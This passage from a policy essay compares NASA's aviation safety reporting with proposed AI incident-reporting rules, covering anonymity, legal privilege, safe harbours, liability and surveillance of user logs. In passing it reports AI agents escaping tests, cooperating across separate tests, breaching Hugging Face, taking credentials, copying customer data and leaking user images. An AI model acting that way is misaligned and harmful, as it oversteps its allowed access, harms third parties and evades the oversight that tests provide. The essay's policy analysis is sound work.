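4. Analysts remove other identifying details, add the report to a public database and warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish the people who filed them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty, provided the person filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no accident, crime or lack of qualification, and the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years.

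The protection for reporters is limited because NASA passes on information about accidents and crimes with the reporter's identity attached. Serious accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence. By the same standard, the attack on Hugging Face would fall outside the scheme because it harmed another company.

The events of 27 June and 5 July fit much better. OpenAI told the maker of the compromised software about one flaw on 6 July, so the ordinary channel for reporting software vulnerabilities worked quickly. But OpenAI seems not to have told anyone outside the company the wider lesson, that agents in separate tests were cooperating. An intermediary could have warned other developers that week, much as a warning about the Dulles approach might have reached TWA's pilots.

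### When there are only a few developers

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of others, but there are perhaps only half a dozen frontier developers. A report that mentioned a cyber test, a shared software service and more than a thousand agents would probably identify OpenAI to anyone in the industry, and removing those details would remove most of what readers could learn from the report.

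The aviation scheme also protects individuals, whereas an AI developer's report would usually come from the company. The FAA's waiver helps pilots who report honest mistakes keep their licences, but it was not designed to address lawsuits, investors or competitors, which are the greater risks for a company.

An intermediary would still be useful in at least three cases:

- **Employees.** A large developer has thousands of staff, so the intermediary could hide who reported a problem even if everyone could guess the company. It would have to be careful with details that only one team knew.
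- **Businesses that deploy agents.** There are thousands of these, and the clinic's supplier could describe the unsent draft and the email permission without identifying itself.
- **Lessons from several developers.** If three companies reported agents escaping similar tests, the intermediary could publish the common weakness without attributing any event to a particular company.

Once NASA has returned the reporter's details, nobody can go back for more evidence, which is a problem when logs matter. An AI intermediary should therefore collect the relevant log extract and ask its questions before it removes the link between report and reporter. For serious incidents it would have to keep the link, because investigators may need to re-run the model months later.

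Anonymity can't protect frontier developers, so they need limits on how others may use their reports. The intermediary could know that a report came from OpenAI but have no power to fine the company and no right to pass the report to an agency that can. Companies would be less comfortable with this than with real anonymity, but it would give their engineers some reason to be candid.

### Protecting the report without hiding the evidence

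Confidentiality encourages reporting, but it can leave victims and the public without an explanation. The public-records exemptions in California, New York and Illinois favor secrecy. NASA withholds the reporter's identity but publishes a de-identified account. State agencies could similarly publish a narrative of each AI incident, waiting longer when the details would help an attacker or identify a company that had only a near miss.

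Secrecy is harder to justify after an attack on someone else. Hugging Face and the customers whose data the agents copied needed to know which credentials the agents had taken. Victims needed that warning right away, although a public summary could wait a few weeks while engineers repaired the flaw.

Legal privilege can restrict access further. In American law, it protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and a related rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. OpenAI says that outside lawyers took part in its response and that experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were retained to assist those lawyers. Companies commonly use this arrangement after a breach, and it can help them argue that the experts' analysis is privileged.

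Companies' arguments that their investigation reports are legally protected don't always succeed. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. But these disputes take months, and lawyers who expect one may discourage engineers from writing down their conclusions. A reporting law could reduce the problem by requiring companies to keep a factual timeline and the original logs separate from legal advice.

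A safe harbour could protect an incident report without protecting the evidence behind it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 US law, takes roughly this approach to cyberattacks. It restricts governments from regulating a company with information they obtained only through its report, and it keeps the report out of court. Regulators and claimants can still seek logs and emails that the company would have had anyway.

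A developer could qualify for legal protection by reporting promptly, preserving the logs, warning anyone its agents had harmed and correcting errors in its first account. It should lose the protection if it knowingly left out something important, as Cruise did. The protection should be strongest for near misses. After real harm, the protection should at most reduce a regulator's penalty and should never reduce compensation to victims.

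At the September hearing, Senator Hawley went further towards liability, arguing that AI developers should pay for the damage their products cause, like other manufacturers. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked instead for more public information about incidents and how well safeguards work, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Strict liability could encourage companies to prevent incidents, but it would also increase the money a company risks by reporting candidly. A safe harbour of the kind above would reduce that conflict, since claimants could still use the logs. Some conflict would remain, because the report might be what led claimants to request the logs.

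### When safety reports become surveillance

Most of the logs from the Hugging Face breach came from tests, so investigators could read them without opening customers' conversations. Investigating incidents in ordinary use would mean reading those conversations. A developer that faces a fine for failing to report an incident has a reason to search every conversation for signs of one, and a government that receives the results may find them useful for other purposes.

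American police generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of stored emails from a provider. The law is less settled on how far similar protection covers conversations with a chatbot. If developers had to attach full conversations to their incident reports, an agency could receive without a warrant material that the police would have needed a warrant to request. People who ask about drugs, abortion, immigration or protest would be among those most at risk, because their questions are easy to search for and may interest authorities that have nothing to do with AI safety.

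The best protection is to define the reporting duty by what the system did. For example, a company can search for failed drafts followed by emails without relying on anything the managers typed. Searching for users who mention a particular drug is a different activity, even with the same software, because it relies on what users typed.

This division doesn't work for every incident, because deliberate misuse also counts as an incident under the OECD's definition. If someone uses a model to plan an attack, their words and perhaps their identity are central to the case. A company should be able to warn the police about an imminent threat to life. In less urgent cases, it could report how its safeguards failed without naming the user, and leave the police to seek the user's identity through the usual legal process.

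An incident-reporting law should also bar agencies from using reports to investigate users for unrelated conduct. When investigators search full logs, the system should record each search, and someone outside the investigating team should review those records. Otherwise, an investigation of a faulty email tool could expand into a general search of patients' letters without anyone noticing.

Removing every identity from the logs could leave a company unable to warn the users affected by an incident. OpenAI has reported that its agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, according to Asianet Newsable. An investigator could study that leak without knowing who the users were, but OpenAI would have to identify them to warn them. The company can give a small team the key that links the codes in the logs to accounts, so that this team can contact the users while investigators work only with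 the codes.
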